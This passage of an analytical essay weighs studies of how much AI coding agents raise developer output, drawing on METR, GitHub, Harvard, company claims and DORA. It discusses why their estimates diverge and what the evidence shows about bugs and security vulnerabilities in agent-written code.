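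Matching explains some of the remaining difference. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on commits but not on lines of code changed. Before adopting agents, the median developer in each of the four adopter groups changed two to four times as many lines a week as the median comparison developer. This suggests that adopters already worked differently, perhaps with more generated code. The gap doesn't by itself inflate the estimate, because the researchers compared each developer with their own past.

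The GitHub study's comparison group also probably makes the gain look too large, while the Harvard study's probably makes it look too small. The true figure for company engineers is probably above 30%, but there is no good reason to think it is close to 741%.

### A slowdown in 2025 and gains elsewhere

METR's first trial found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, while nearly every study of coding output found an increase. Both findings can be true of the same developer, because participants in that trial also seem to have written more lines of code per hour.

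Comparing completion times also assumes that developers produce the same work with and without AI. In the follow-up, some participants told METR that the quality of their work differed with AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Extra time on a task may be worthwhile if the resulting code is better tested.

Some of the gains in other studies may come from running several agents at once, which METR's trials could miss. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of OpenAI Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. But these users are a minority, so this can't explain the whole difference between those gains and METR's slowdown.

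The participants' long experience with their projects matters at least as much. Most developers in the larger studies probably had more to gain from AI, since few people know all the code they work on that well.

The studies also cover different periods. METR's developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, while the GitHub study includes months of work with Opus 4.5 and the November Harvard data run to August 2026. METR's later estimates moved towards a speed-up. For newly recruited developers in late 2025, the interval ran from 15% less time to 9% more, or from 18% more tasks an hour to about 8% fewer. The 13.7% rise in resolved issues at the firms in the Harvard study falls inside that range, and METR's estimate probably understates the speed-up.

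The slowdown is therefore good evidence about experts using early-2025 tools in code they knew, and it doesn't contradict the later gains. It is still unclear how much these experts gain from the agents of late 2026.

### Company claims and the average firm

Merged lines rose eightfold at Anthropic, a 700% increase, compared with a 44% increase at the Harvard firms in November. Part of the gap is due to Anthropic's lack of a comparison group. Industry-wide growth probably explains little of it, though, because the median company in DX's data merged only about 8% more pull requests over 15 months.

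Some company figures measure delivered work even less directly than lines of code do. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, report that the company's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (pieces of text written by a model) in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many, which probably doesn't mean that they did 13 times as much legal work. Much of what models write also goes unused. In SALT-NLP's *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of about 18,000 coding sessions from public projects, 59.4% of the code agents produced survived into commits.

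Still, part of the difference is probably real, because AI companies have reorganised their work more than most. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes the opposite case, in which leaders hand out AI tools and hear about local gains while the company's performance barely changes. A firm in the Harvard coding-agent study that bought licences and kept its old review rules would fit that description.

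The interviews can't show how much reorganisation helps. Anthropic interviewed its own customers, and a company that reorganised its teams without benefit is unlikely to call the result valuable. Firms that reorganise may also have been better managed to begin with.

Even after heavy discounting, Kwa's central estimate is that Anthropic's researchers get 2.5 times as much done, a gain of 150%. That is hard to reconcile with the average increase of 13.7% in resolved issues at the firms in the Harvard study. Research output and Jira issues are different things, and Anthropic's staff had better models earlier. Those differences could explain a large gap, but nobody has measured whether they explain one this large.

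### The effect on one developer

After these adjustments, the studies still disagree about how much an agent adds to one person's output. If two-thirds of the engineers at the Harvard firms used agents, the November rise of 35.7% in pull requests implies a rise of about 54% per user, close to the GitHub study's 65%. But Microsoft's engineers merged only 24% more pull requests after they started using command-line agents. All of them were users, so averaging in non-users can't explain the lower figure.

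Microsoft's engineers already had an agent in their code editors, which may explain much of the difference. Merged pull requests should also rise less than submitted ones if reviewers reject more of them. But the GitHub figure includes some of the extra work people do when they happen to be busy, and the two-thirds take-up used for the Harvard firms is only an assumption. If take-up were 90%, their gain per user would be 40%.

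Productivity gains from AI may vary too much between developers for one number to describe them. Among GitHub's synchronous-agent adopters, pull requests rose by 262% in the least active tenth and by 9% in the most active tenth. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* adds that the factors that lead people to adopt AI probably differ from those that determine how much they would gain, and that skilled or experienced workers may be more likely to adopt it. The average gain among current users could therefore be a poor guide to what the remaining engineers would gain if their firm required everyone to use an agent.

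The evidence on an individual developer's finished work is even more limited, because the Harvard estimate covers whole firms and the releases in the GitHub study aren't always the developer's own.

### Whether quality falls

The findings on quality are harder to reconcile. At the Harvard firms, bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. In open-source projects, Awan found slightly better testing after developers began working with agents. But Barnett found that agents' merged pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix, and Faros found 54% more bugs per developer at high AI adoption.

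Barnett's result would imply a large increase in repairs at a typical Harvard firm. Suppose developers there used to merge 100 pull requests a month, of which ten later needed a fix. Agents then add 35.7 more, and about 15% of those need one:

10 + (35.7 × 0.15) ≈ 15.4

That is 54% more repairs, the same as the increase in bugs that Faros found. The match is partly coincidence, because the example assumes that agents wrote all the additional pull requests and no others, and that reviewers accepted every one. But the example does show that we need an explanation for why bug reports stayed flat at the firms in the Harvard study.

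Many repairs may never become bug reports. Agents made most of the fixes to their own pull requests in Barnett's data, and a developer who notices a fault can have the agent correct it without opening an issue in Jira. Woodruff suggests instead that reviewers at the Harvard firms caught the faults and sent the code back, so the slow reviews served as a safeguard. On public GitHub, where most people in Hua's sample merged their own pull requests, more faults would get through.

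The security results follow a similar pattern. SALT-NLP, a Stanford research group, ran an automatic security scanner on every commit in its collection. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines as commits written by people, and 3.2 times as many as commits written by people and agents together. Jointly written code therefore had only about 19% more vulnerabilities per line than human code (3.8 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 1.19). People may hand over whole programs mainly when they are building quick prototypes, which would make agents look worse than they are. But if the difference is mostly due to how closely people are involved, the average vulnerability rate will rise as people become less involved. The share of sessions in which agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code rose from 18.3% in February 2026 to 52.6% by early September.

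These explanations account less well for failures in production. DORA and Faros both associate heavier AI use with less stable software, and many of the organisations they cover do review their code. *The bottleneck AI coding assistants moved rather than removed* cites DORA's 2025 finding that about 40% of teams combine high throughput with high stability, so instability isn't inevitable. Those teams may have better tests or software that is easier to maintain, but DORA's survey can't distinguish between these possibilities.
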